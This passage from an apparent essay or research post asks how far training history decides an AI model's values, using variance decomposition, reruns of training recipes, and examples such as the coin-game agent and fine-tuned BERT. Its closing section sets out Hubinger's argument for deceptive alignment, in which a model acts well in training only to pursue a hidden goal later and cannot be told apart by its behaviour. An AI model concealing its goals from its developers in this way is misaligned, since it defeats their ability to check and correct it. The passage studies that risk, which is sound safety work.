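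The first commenter agreed that such interventions probably exist but would not call this path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference across the runs that the process actually generates. They therefore disagreed mostly about the term. The distinction between accidents and deliberate interventions still matters when interpreting reruns, because varying the seed measures only the effect of accidents. Baines and colleagues could reverse a model's motivation by changing 2% of its fine-tuning examples, and running more seeds would not have revealed this. A developer can use this sensitivity to correct a model, but later fine-tuning by a customer can undo the correction.

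### From contingent values to unpredictable ones

Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are right that kindness depends on a particular history. It does not follow that one fixed training recipe gives unpredictable values. The total variation in some value V can be split by recipe, R:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | R]) + E[Var(V | R)]

The first term is how much the average result differs between recipes. The second is how much reruns of the same recipe differ, averaged over recipes. Suppose four equally common recipes produce average kindness scores of 10, 30, 70 and 90, and reruns of each have a standard deviation of 2. The first term is then 1,000 and the second is 4. Kindness depends almost entirely on the recipe, but anyone who keeps to one recipe can predict the result to within a few points.

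An argument from other possible histories concerns the first term. Rerunning a recipe measures the second term, which was relatively small for Llama's political opinions but large for the pattern of refusals.

The contingency argument still has some force because developers rarely reuse the same recipe. Each new frontier model has new data, a new design or new rewards, so it may end up with different values. Good results from the old recipe are evidence about the new model only if the changes don't affect the value in question. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably argue that human history gives us reason not to assume this.

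### Repeatable and intended

Engineers want results that are both repeatable and intended, but a process can produce the same unintended result every time, or produce the intended result only on some runs.

| | What the designer wanted | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| In nearly every run | Robots share food when relatedness is high enough | A game agent goes right instead of seeking the coin |
| In some runs only | Claude's populations cooperate in the donor game | BERT judges sentences by whether their words match |

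The coin game is a real experiment, and according to Hubinger the agent always learned to go right. He also describes a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it always sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have fitted the training data just as well.

What a developer should do depends on where her process falls in the table. If only some runs go wrong, she can look for a good one and keep it. If every run goes wrong in the same way, more runs would waste money, and she has to change the training, for instance by moving the coin. The advantage of a repeatable failure is that she needs only one model to discover and study it.

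This is also why more consistent training is not always better. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk (2023) suggested that longer pretraining makes the outcome of fine-tuning depend less on chance. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often end in separate valleys, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data, do not. If so, a developer could make fine-tuning more repeatable by pretraining for longer. But Kirk warned that the result would be "not necessarily on a good path", and that developers would be less able to adjust it. He described the idea as speculative, and later BERT experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues count against it as a general rule.

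The most worrying case would be a repeatable failure that tests can't detect. Hubinger's talk is about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. He argues that training may favour such models even if path dependence is low. A model that truly shares its developers' goal has to contain a full description of that goal, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out what the developers want from its general knowledge of the world. If training favours simple solutions, every run might produce a deceptive model.

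This argument assumes that both kinds of model understand the training process very well and that the developers' goal is complicated. The deceptive model needs extra reasoning each time it acts, which counts against it if training favours fast solutions. Hubinger calls his account a simplified story and does not know how strong the preference for deception would be.

He measures that preference in bits. At 10 bits, an honest model would be about a thousand times less likely than a deceptive one, so a developer would need roughly 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of producing at least one honest model. At 10,000 bits, no feasible number of runs would be enough. Even if a run did produce an honest model, the developer could not identify it by its behaviour in training, because the deceptive models would behave the same way.
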